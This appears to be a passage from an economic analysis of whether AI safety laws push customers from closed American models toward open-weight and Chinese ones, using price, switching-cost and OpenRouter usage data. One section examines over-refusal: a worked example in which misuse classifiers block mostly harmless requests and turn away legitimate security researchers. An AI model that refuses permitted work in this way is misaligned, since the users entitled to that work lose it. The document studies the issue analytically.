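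A duty raises the most profitable price if it adds to c, the cost of producing each token, as it would if a developer had to run a second model to screen every request. Fixed costs can also raise prices indirectly, by keeping small companies out of the market and leaving the others with less competition. And a developer that has been selling cheaply to win customers might raise its prices when its costs go up.

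### The price gap that already exists

Closed models were already much more expensive than Chinese open-weight ones before most of these duties took effect. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence but handled less than 30% of the tokens.

The price gap at the top of the market has since narrowed. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 for K3, against $50 for Claude Fable 5. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the main models of that month. The evaluation cost is the cost of running each model through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which tests reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge.

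| Model | Input price | Output price | Evaluation cost | Output price below Fable 5 | Evaluation cost below Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 40% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 50% | 33% |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 70% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 91% | 87% |
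| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 88% | 89% |

*Prices are per million tokens.*

K3's output price was 70% below Fable 5's, but the whole evaluation cost only 57% less. Customers pay for every token a model generates, including the reasoning it writes before its answer, and some models write much more than others. K3 generated about 130 million output tokens during the evaluation, about twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens account for about $1,950 of its $2,437 bill. Fable 5 must have generated fewer than K3, because its entire bill would have bought at most 113 million output tokens at $50 per million. K3 was also less than half as fast, which matters to a programmer waiting for an answer.

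A compliance surcharge is tiny compared with these differences. Even at ten times the estimated cost, it would add about $40 to the $5,631 evaluation, while a customer could already save about $3,200 by moving to K3. A small increase will still make some customers leave, and how many depends on how strongly users respond to price. But nearly every company that left Fable 5 to save money would have had the same reason to leave without the law. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

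The cheapest model to evaluate, xAI's Grok 4.5, was also American and closed. It cost slightly less than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, although it scored below the best models. A customer who cares only about price therefore does not have to choose a Chinese or open-weight model.

### Later releases

A law could delay a model by requiring tests before release, by imposing a waiting period, or by exposing the developer to liability that makes its lawyers cautious. None of the four laws compared earlier makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve a model, so the delay comes from the time the required work takes.

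Internal evaluation could delay a model's release by months. The Future Society's calculation assumed it would take three months for a model at 10^24 FLOP, four months at 10^25 and more than five at 10^26. If a team of five started only after training finished, customers would wait five months for a model that cost the developer €1.4 million in compliance. A team of 27 could do the same work in about a month, if it divides neatly, and some tests can run during training. Developers can therefore avoid much of the delay, and they have a strong commercial incentive to do so.

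Europe has the longest record of late launches, but privacy and competition law caused most of the well-known ones. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information about privacy. Meta delayed its AI assistant in 2024 because the same regulator objected to training on Facebook and Instagram posts. The two decisions that SB 1047's critics cited also involved these laws. Apple said that the Digital Markets Act's requirements for compatibility with rivals' products could compromise users' privacy and security. Meta said it withheld its Llama model because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, but the underlying dispute was again over data protection. More recent research also attributes delays to privacy rules, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout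 in Europe, study says* (2026).

OpenAI delayed a product for some European users in the autumn of 2026, after the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had become enforceable. On September 29, it launched Dots, agents that run continuously and have their own computer and browser in the cloud. ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not use them, and OpenAI gave no date for a European launch. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reported that Business Premium customers had access everywhere. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026), and to consumers in the rest of Europe.

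The AI Act probably does not explain the delay. It does not apply in Britain or Switzerland, and its duties on a general-purpose model are the same whether a consumer or a business uses it. Dots also ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released. Privacy law fits the pattern better, because all the excluded countries have similar data protection rules and an agent that reads a person's email and accounts handles a great deal of personal data. A business that uses such an agent takes on part of the legal responsibility for that data.

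European consumers who wanted this kind of agent had few alternatives from the large American companies. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that neither Meta's agent, Muse, launched on September 8, nor Anthropic's Claude Duet, offered in preview on October 21, had reached European consumers by early December. People are more likely to turn to uncovered developers when every covered developer is delayed at once than when only one is. However, most of the people affected still had ChatGPT and could wait.

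Governments can also slow a release without passing a law. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that OpenAI scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026 after requests from the US government. Critics said such restrictions were holding back American companies just as China was closing the gap.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

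Developers sometimes delay a model without legal pressure, which makes it possible to study the effects of delay separately from those of regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced several such steps at Anthropic, the company he runs.

Press reports often treated two of these steps as one. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as calling the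 delays "costly". He also wrote that they had pushed back some launches.

A law could have required a delay much like the one Rojas (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Rojas points out that the models already on sale remained available. A user would have a reason to leave only if a competitor released something better during the delay.

Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). After a six-week delay, a developer with a six-month lead over Chinese models would still be more than four months ahead of them, but it could easily fall behind OpenAI or Google, whose models are covered by the same laws. Short delays are therefore more likely to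 move customers to other covered developers than to Chinese models. A rule that delayed all covered developers by six months, however, could eliminate that lead.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is weak evidence about customers, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have affected the price.

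The pause is also an imperfect stand-in for a law. Anthropic chose the timing and could end the delay if customers started leaving, while a company under a legal duty could not. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set it back very little. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI also chose to delay GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns. A law requiring such delays might therefore change little.

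### A more restricted service

Duties to prevent misuse, such as the AI Act's duty to reduce risks or SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, can lead developers to make their models refuse more often. A company worried about being fined or sued over an attack it fails to stop has a reason to block doubtful requests, since much of the harm from a mistaken refusal falls on its customers. SB 53 puts less pressure on large developers because they write their own safety frameworks.

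Mistaken refusals can outnumber correct ones because malicious requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of harmless requests. It will block 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If the developer makes the classifier stricter to catch the last five malicious requests, it will block even more harmless ones.

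These mistakes affect some users more than others. Someone asking for a recipe will almost never trigger a classifier for cyberattacks. But a security researcher testing a client's network asks for the same things as a criminal, such as code that exploits a known flaw, and the classifier has no access to the contract that makes the work legal. The researcher therefore has a strong reason to run an open-weight model privately. Kitson reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the leading American models on certain cybersecurity benchmarks, so it may be good enough for some of this work.

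It is harder to show how many people leave because of refusals. Token counts record which model handled a request but not why the customer chose it, and an open-weight model is usually cheaper as well as less restricted. The companies Kitson describes, including Coinbase and Shopify, turned to Chinese models mainly to cut costs. They are not representative of security researchers, who may be few and account for little of the total traffic. Refusals could still matter for safety if they drive away people who find and fix weaknesses, or if the people who leave include those the classifier was right to block.

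The number of requests refused under a duty to prevent misuse depends partly on how developers comply. They can build more accurate classifiers, which let through more legitimate work while stopping the same number of attacks. They can also check who a customer is and give approved organisations a less restricted model. Both measures replace some of the restriction with delay or cost. Anthropic, for example, decided to hold back new models until its classifiers improved.

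Some customers may prefer a model whose developer has legal duties, contrary to the second link in the critics' argument. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented handling of their data, systems that auditors can inspect and a company they can hold to a contract. Downloaded weights provide none of these, though an American host can supply some. Published safety reports and outside evaluations also give cautious buyers more to rely on.

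### Loss of access

A regulator that can remove a model from the market can affect users more abruptly than one that only raises the developer's costs. The European Commission's recall power and New York's filing requirement both create this risk, and SB 1047's shutdown duty would have too. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of an American export restriction, which is quite different from the testing and disclosure duties in those laws.

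Businesses may react to such a power even if nobody uses it. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a closed model and would lose $500,000 if the model were suddenly withdrawn. A 2% annual chance of that costs the company an average of $10,000 a year. The compliance surcharge calculated earlier would cost it about $700, or $7,000 if the true compliance costs were ten times higher. A small risk of withdrawal can therefore cost a business more than the compliance surcharge, which supports Li and Lofgren's objection to the shutdown duty.

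A customer who moves to another hosted model still faces a version of this risk. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Open weights offer better protection, because a customer can move the same model to a different host or run it on its own machines.

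## What it costs to switch models

A price rise or a new refusal drives a customer away only if switching is worth the trouble. Economists call this trouble the switching cost, which includes the money, work and risk of changing models but not the price of the new one. A programmer with a small project might switch in an afternoon, while a company whose product depends on one model may need weeks of testing first. Usage data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that small price changes shift very little use between models, but a tenfold price gap can lead a whole company to switch.

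### What a customer has to redo

Changing the connection is usually the easiest part of switching models. Software sends requests to a model in a fixed format, and newer model developers copy the formats that programmers already use. DeepSeek accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, according to Sacra's *DeepSeek OpenAI Compatibility Tradeoff*. Programmers can often keep their code and change only the web address and the model's name. This works even in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

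Routing services make switching even easier. The largest, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models through one account and one format, and charges a 5.5% fee on the credits customers buy. Customers can also name a backup model to take over when their first choice is unavailable. Most of the public data on demand for models comes from OpenRouter, so it describes people who find switching unusually easy.

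The expensive work of switching comes after a company has connected to the new model. Companies write long instructions, or prompts, and adjust them until a particular model behaves as they want. Another model may respond differently to the same words, so staff have to rewrite the prompts and test the results. Taboga adds to this work the settings and permissions of coding agents, which companies build into the process that checks and releases their software. Users of a chat app have less to rebuild, but they cannot easily move their old conversations, or the information the app has stored about them, to a rival app.

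Companies that want to host a model themselves also have to choose the hardware, check that the downloaded files contain no malware and decide who is responsible for what the model does, according to technology executives cited in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026). They also lose a supplier they could have held to a contract.

### Lindy and other companies that tried to move

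Lindy, the start-up that switched from Claude to DeepSeek, sells an assistant that manages email and calendars. Its Anthropic bill was larger than the payroll for its two dozen or so employees, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced in June 2026 that all its traffic had moved. But in the company's own engineering account, *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc wrote that most of the traffic had moved, and that Claude still ran when a user chose it or a task needed a stronger model. Costs on the migrated traffic fell by about 90%.

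Škvorc's team first replayed real tasks through several Chinese models and compared the results. It adjusted the prompts until DeepSeek V4 Flash scored roughly as well as the old set-up. Then it gave the new model to a small group of users, including Lindy's own staff, and tracked for weeks whether they used the assistant less. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had passed the offline tests but failed almost at once with real users, one of whom said it felt as if the assistant had had brain surgery overnight.

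The same model also scored differently on different hosts, perhaps because some ran compressed versions. Customers therefore have to test a model and its host together. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) describes choosing a host as a trade-off between delay, speed, cost and risk, among hosts that support the customer's request format and accept long enough inputs.

Lindy now has the tests and an automatic method for improving prompts, so its next switch should cost less. That switch could be back to Claude, since Crivello said he would return if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*.

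Companies with large bills move first because they recover the cost of switching sooner. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a migration costs $30,000 in staff time and cuts the bill by 90%. A company that spends $1 million a year on a model recovers the cost in 12 days, while one that spends $10,000 needs more than three years. A compliance surcharge is a much weaker reason to move. At $7,000 a year on a $1 million bill, the higher of the two figures calculated earlier, a migration that only avoided the surcharge would take over four years to pay for itself.

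Other companies had similar reasons to try cheaper models. Firetiger, whose agents investigate software failures, had mainly used Claude for a year, and running models was the largest direct cost of its service (Firetiger's *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything*). Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 and tested it on 100 legal tasks. According to results quoted by the investor Tunguz, the fine-tuned model fully passed 15% of the tasks and cost $84 to run, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14% and cost $954. The one-task difference shows only that the two models performed similarly. Kimi had passed 11% before fine-tuning, so matching Opus required additional training.

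The maker of the coding tool Cursor trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 further to create its own model, Composer. Programmers who pick Composer may not know they are using an altered Chinese model. The company did the expensive work once for all its customers, who could then switch models by choosing from a menu.

Comment.io, a new company building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth two or three extra weeks spent fixing its mistakes. He also said that monthly subscriptions gave his company tokens at a steep discount, which he did not expect to last. Subscribers with such a discount save less by switching than the difference in list prices.

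### What customers did when new models appeared

Only a handful of companies chose to report their experience, and those that switch successfully are more likely to do so. For a broader picture, Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and examined how use of rival models changed around three major releases.

Customers adopted all three new models quickly, and the initial jump in use levelled off within weeks, but not all of the models took users from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became more popular than several cheap rivals without any visible drop in their use, so customers seem to have used it for new work.

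This method compares use before and after an event, so anything else that happened in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could distort the result. But the Claude pattern appeared again a few months later. Demirer and colleagues extended the data through 2025 and found that Claude 4 Sonnet also took most of its initial use from the previous Sonnet.

Fradkin also found a lot of multi-homing, or the use of several models side by side. The coding apps Cline and Roo Code both sent large amounts of work to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Customers who already use a second model can give it more work at almost no switching cost. But each app's total combines many people's usage, and each person might use only one model.

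Data on individual companies suggest that many stuck to one model. Using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to almost 50% between July 2023 and June 2025. But most of the firms with several models gave over 90% of their work to one of them, which looks more like experimenting than dividing up tasks. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many of these firms were probably choosing between versions of GPT.

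Some customers also stayed with a model after newer ones appeared. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. Its authors work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, and include Anjney Midha, the critic of SB 1047. Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month.

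According to the study, these people found the first model able to do a job they needed and built their systems around it. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, apparently after trying alternatives, which would be unlikely if switching were difficult for them.

### Why so few people used the cheaper models

In mid-2025, OpenRouter's customers had not moved to cheap open-weight models in large numbers, although we would expect them to if switching is easy. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 with independent test scores. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, although they cost around six times as much as open models on average. Open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. In the first half of 2025, they took about 13 weeks to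 match the best closed score on that test, down from 27 a year earlier.

Many customers paid more for a model with lower scores. Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Across the market, customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores.

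Nagle and Yue then calculated that average prices would fall by about 70% if every customer of a closed model switched to an open one that was both cheaper and better on a given test, wherever one existed. Across the whole market, that would have saved customers about $25 billion in 2025. This total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from OpenRouter, which handles only about 1% of the market. It also leaves out the cost of switching, as Nagle acknowledges in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* The $25 billion is therefore better understood as a rough estimate of what customers paid for everything the test scores don't measure, including the convenience of not switching.

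Nagle and Yue could not separate the possible reasons, but other evidence helps to judge them.

Switching costs explain why an established product stays on its old model. They are a less convincing explanation for new products, which have no old prompts to rewrite. Taboga estimates that use of OpenRouter grew about fourteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, so most of the work there at the end of that year was new. Some of it came from existing customers expanding what they already had, but many people must have chosen closed models for new products.

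Lindy's experience with Kimi K2.5 directly supports *unmeasured quality*, because the model did well in the company's own tests but badly with its users. Public tests resemble a company's real work even less than its own tests do. A model that answers science questions well may still write clumsy emails or lose track of a long task. Fradkin suspected something similar when he found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its users despite costing more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scoring lower on a coding test.

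*Trust* covers concerns such as whether a supplier will accept liability or whether a foreign model is secure. Some are reasonable, but Nagle and Yue also met organisations that mistakenly thought using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept their questions even if the model ran on the organisation's own servers.

*Poor information* would mean that customers had not noticed the better offers. Fradkin found that people adopt new models within weeks, which counts against this explanation, at least for well-publicised releases. But Nagle and Yue also observed that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model. Inattention or switching costs could explain why those customers stayed where they were, but distrust of open models cannot.

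The effect of a rule depends on why customers stay with closed models. Customers who stay because closed models are better for their work will not switch over a small compliance cost. But if they stay because they have never compared the alternatives, almost any disruption could prompt them to look. A refusal or a sudden loss of access might then cause more switching than the disruption alone would justify, because customers would discover that they could already have been saving money.

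Closed models later lost their 80% share. According to Taboga, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Taboga's figures are not directly comparable with the 80%, since they cover only those four companies. Total use of the four companies' closed models still grew during those months, so much of the change came from new work going to other models. But whatever kept OpenRouter's customers on closed models in 2025 was not permanent.

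### How strongly use responds to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of −2, a 1% price rise reduces the amount people buy by 2%. The two published estimates for AI models differ by a factor of almost twenty, largely because they measure different things.

Aubakirova and colleagues compared models with different prices and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. The comparison probably understates how much customers care about price, because expensive models tend to be better, and the users they attract with quality can hide the loss of customers put off by the price.

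Demirer and colleagues separated the effect of price from that of quality by comparing different hosts of the same open-weight model. If two companies run identical weights and one cuts its price, quality cannot explain much of the change in use. Using over 32,000 daily observations, they estimated a price elasticity of −1.11. Without controls for differences between models, the estimate shrank to −0.55, which shows how much hidden quality can distort the result.

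The −1.11 estimate is still not ideal for judging regulation, because it measures how readily customers move between sellers of the same model, which requires no new prompts and little testing. Customers would presumably be slower to move to a different model. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response is not a customer's decision. For a small price rise over a few weeks, −1.11 is therefore more likely to overstate the response than to understate it. Over a year or more, customers have time to rewrite and test their systems, so the response could be larger.

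### Where the customers who leave would go

Elasticity measures how much use a model would lose, and the diversion ratio measures the share of that loss a particular rival would gain. If 100 customers leave model A and 15 of them go to model B, the diversion ratio from A to B is 15%.

Economists often estimate it with a logit model, which gives each product a value v and predicts its market share s from the values of all the products on offer:

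s(B) = e^v(B) ÷ (the sum of e^v over all products)

If A becomes slightly less attractive, its share falls in proportion to s(A) × (1 − s(A)), and B's share rises in proportion to s(A) × s(B). Dividing the gain by the loss gives the diversion ratio:

diversion from A to B = s(B) ÷ (1 − s(A))

In other words, the customers who leave A divide themselves among the other products according to how popular those products already are.

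This example uses Aubakirova and colleagues' average token shares, in which closed models from outside China had 70%, Chinese open-weight models 13% and other open-weight models about 14%. Suppose the remaining 3% went to closed Chinese models, and that one large American developer, A, had 20% of the market. For simplicity, every user accounts for the same number of tokens.

| Destination | Share of the market | Share of the users who leave A |
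|---|---|---|
| Other closed models from outside China | 50% | 62.5% |
| Open-weight models from outside China | 14% | 17.5% |
| Chinese open-weight models | 13% | 16.25% |
| Closed Chinese models | 3% | 3.75% |

On these figures, 37.5% of the people who leave A would switch to an open-weight or Chinese model. The rules still cover some of those models, because OpenAI and other large American companies also publish some open-weight models.

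The next table combines this ratio with the elasticity of −1.11. The first two price rises are the surcharges calculated earlier for a large developer, at the estimated compliance cost and at ten times that cost. The last row covers the case where all closed models from outside China raise their prices together.

| Who raises prices | Price rise | Users who leave | Leavers who reach open-weight or Chinese models | Original users who end up there |
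|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.07% | 0.08% | 37.5% | 0.03% |
| A alone | 0.7% | 0.78% | 37.5% | 0.29% |
| A alone | 10% | 11% | 37.5% | 4% |
| All closed models from outside China | 0.7% | 0.78% | 100% | 0.78% |

At the estimated compliance cost, about 3 in 10,000 users would move from A to an open-weight or Chinese model. If users respond less to price, as Aubakirova and colleagues estimate, fewer than 2 in 10,000 would move even if compliance cost ten times as much.

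The critics' argument is stronger when a rule affects every covered developer equally, because users can no longer avoid the price rise by switching to another covered model. But the 0.78% in the last row is probably too high. It assumes that everyone who leaves switches to another model rather than using less AI, and it applies an elasticity that Demirer and colleagues measured between sellers of the same product. They expect the response across the whole market to be much smaller.

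A well-known weakness of the logit formula is that it ignores how similar products are. People who leave a product tend to choose something like it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, nearly all the visible loss fell on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the formula would have predicted that every model would lose users in proportion to its size. A programmer who pays a premium for Claude would probably switch to another strong coding model, and in 2025 that usually meant another closed one. For such customers, 37.5% is probably too high.

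For others it may be far too low, because which models count as similar depends on why the customer is leaving. A security researcher who leaves because of refusals gains little by switching to another company that must prevent the same misuse, and may go straight to an open-weight model. Someone leaving to save money could also choose xAI's cheap closed model. Duties that cause more refusals are therefore more likely than small price rises to send people to the models that worry the critics, even if fewer people leave.

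### Consumers, developers, large firms and regulated buyers

The studies of demand cover programmers and companies that pay by the token, but not people who use ChatGPT or Claude through an app, who are the largest group of users. These consumers can easily try a rival, since they can install a second app in a minute and keep the first. Giving up the old app is harder because their conversations are stored in it. Price is unlikely to make them switch, since a 0.07% surcharge on a $20 monthly subscription is about 1.4 cents.

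Independent developers and start-ups can switch models most easily. They often use routing services, have few approval procedures and are directly affected by high model costs. Crivello said that every founder he knew in AI had switched to Chinese models or was considering it, although the founders he knows are probably in similar circumstances to his own. Many such companies still use American models because they lose more money from mistakes than they spend on tokens.

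Large firms were mostly still experimenting with open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC told Kulp that the models were among the three topics clients raised most, but that he had not seen companies use them at scale. SmartBear, a software company, was testing whether it could send some simpler requests to open-weight models. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, was considering them as protection against changes in token prices while still relying mainly on Anthropic and Amazon. Firms like these are more likely to move one task at a time than to leave a supplier altogether.

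A large firm that wants open weights can also choose an American model. Tanium, a cybersecurity company, was evaluating Inkling, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Its chief technology officer, Harman Kaur, said Chinese models tended to perform better, but she did not know whether Tanium wanted to offer them to customers.

Regulated buyers, such as banks and hospitals, have reasons to stay with established suppliers and reasons to switch to open-weight models. Taboga expects them to stay because they need audits and a supplier that can be held liable. Kulp, however, reports that open-weight models are more popular in heavily regulated industries than elsewhere. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, told him that these businesses want to keep their data on their own machines. Both accounts can be right, because a bank that runs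 a model itself keeps control of its customers' records but takes on responsibility for the model's mistakes. The bank would also have to pay for its own security review and testing, which makes switching slow and expensive. As a result, even a model that its developer has barely tested may be checked carefully before any of the bank's customers use it.

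## How far use has moved to open-weight and Chinese models

The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lost most of their share of OpenRouter's tokens between January and July 2026. Yet Taboga estimates that their traffic on the platform had grown almost fortyfold since January 2025.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four companies | All other models | Four companies' share |
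|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

*Trillions of tokens a week.*

The four companies' traffic nearly tripled between January and July 2026, but their share fell because traffic to all other models rose more than fifteenfold. Taboga's category for those other models includes open-weight models from American companies and closed models from smaller companies, as well as Chinese models.

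If the four companies had kept their 62% share, they would have processed about 36 trillion tokens in that July week instead of 13 trillion. The difference of 23 trillion overstates how much existing work they lost, because low prices create new uses. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, according to a Forkast article by Park. At the lower price, a company might have an agent reread all its code every night, which it would not do at the higher price.

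### American companies on OpenRouter

In the first half of 2025, American companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models. From February 8, 2026, the share was above 30% every week and peaked at 46%, according to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026).

A chart in *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, shows Chinese models with about 58% of American companies' use in July, after a brief 63% at the start of the month. Chinese models overtook American ones among these companies in March, according to the same chart. CNBC's figures may be lower because it published them on July 7 and they miss the July jump, or because the two sources define American companies differently.

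Chinese models kept their lead on the platform as a whole through the autumn. The weekly totals below come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Week | All models | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
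|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.7 (50%) | 19.0 (11%) |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.2 (53%) | 19.2 (9%) |

*Trillions of tokens a week.*

The November totals cover only the nine most-used models, and the earlier ones probably have a similar limit, since they leave over a third of all tokens unaccounted for. News reports often present these numbers as the two countries' full shares, but the Chinese percentages are minimums. The American ones may be far too low, because customers spread their work over many versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini that individually fall outside the top nine.

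### What OpenRouter's figures leave out

OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it. Yicai Global notes that this excludes developers' own interfaces, the large cloud platforms, models that companies run themselves and consumer apps. Claude usage bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, for example, does not appear in the data. OpenRouter's customers also find it unusually easy to switch models.

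Token counts give the most weight to users who run the most automated work. One programmer with a team of agents can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions. Agents generated about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens by the autumn, roughly seven times as many as people did directly, according to *2026* (2026), Menlo Ventures' annual report on business use of AI. In November, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 38% of all tokens on the platform.

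Free offers can also inflate the numbers. Developers sometimes give away a new model for its first weeks, and people send it work they would not pay for. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that programmers tried a model called Ox Alpha in August before Zhipu, a Chinese developer, revealed that it had built the model. Those programmers could not have been choosing a Chinese model on purpose.

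High token counts do not imply high revenue either. DeepSeek made the most-used model on OpenRouter, but Nolan reports that the company earned only $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026. Other companies can host DeepSeek's open weights without paying it, so its revenue understates how much people use its models.

### Other gateways and company spending

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, and Databricks, which sells data-management software, also run gateways like OpenRouter's. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) includes Vercel's figures for August. Databricks publishes an index based on more than 10,000 organisations, according to *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives the index's main results. Both companies profit when customers use several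 models through their gateways, so they have a reason to publicise the trend.

In September 2026, Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American executives for Menlo Ventures. Together, the executives controlled over $4 billion of AI spending. Menlo has conflicting interests because it has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, has less at stake, and its index records what its customers pay for.

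| Data | What it measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Taboga) | Tokens outside the four companies' closed models | 38% (January 2026) | 77% (July 2026) |
| Vercel (Kitson) | Tokens on open-weight models | – | 56% (August 2026) |
| Databricks (Blake) | Tokens on open-weight models | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) |
| Menlo Ventures | American companies' tokens on open-weight models | 11% (September 2025) | 19% (September 2026) |
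| Menlo Ventures | American companies' model spending on open-weight models | 6% (September 2025) | 4% (September 2026) |
| Ramp (Nolan) | AI-buying businesses that pay a platform for serving open-weight and Chinese models | 4.5% (January 2026) | 6.1% (July 2026) |

Every measure of tokens that covers more than one date shows a clear rise, but the share of spending fell. Prices explain why. Open-weight models cost American companies an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a report on the Menlo survey. With 19% of the tokens, the open-weight share of spending should be

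(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

which matches Menlo's figure. Spending on open-weight models still grew in dollars. Their token use rose 22.5-fold in a year while their average price fell to less than a third, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), so companies spent about seven times as much on them. Token use of closed models rose 12.1-fold.

Chinese developers' models received 89% of the open-weight spending, or about 3.6% of what American companies spent on models. Moonshot's Kimi models alone accounted for 61% of the open-weight spending, partly because K3 costs far more than most open-weight models. Anthropic's share of spending on developer interfaces rose from 40% to 55% over the same year, and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%.

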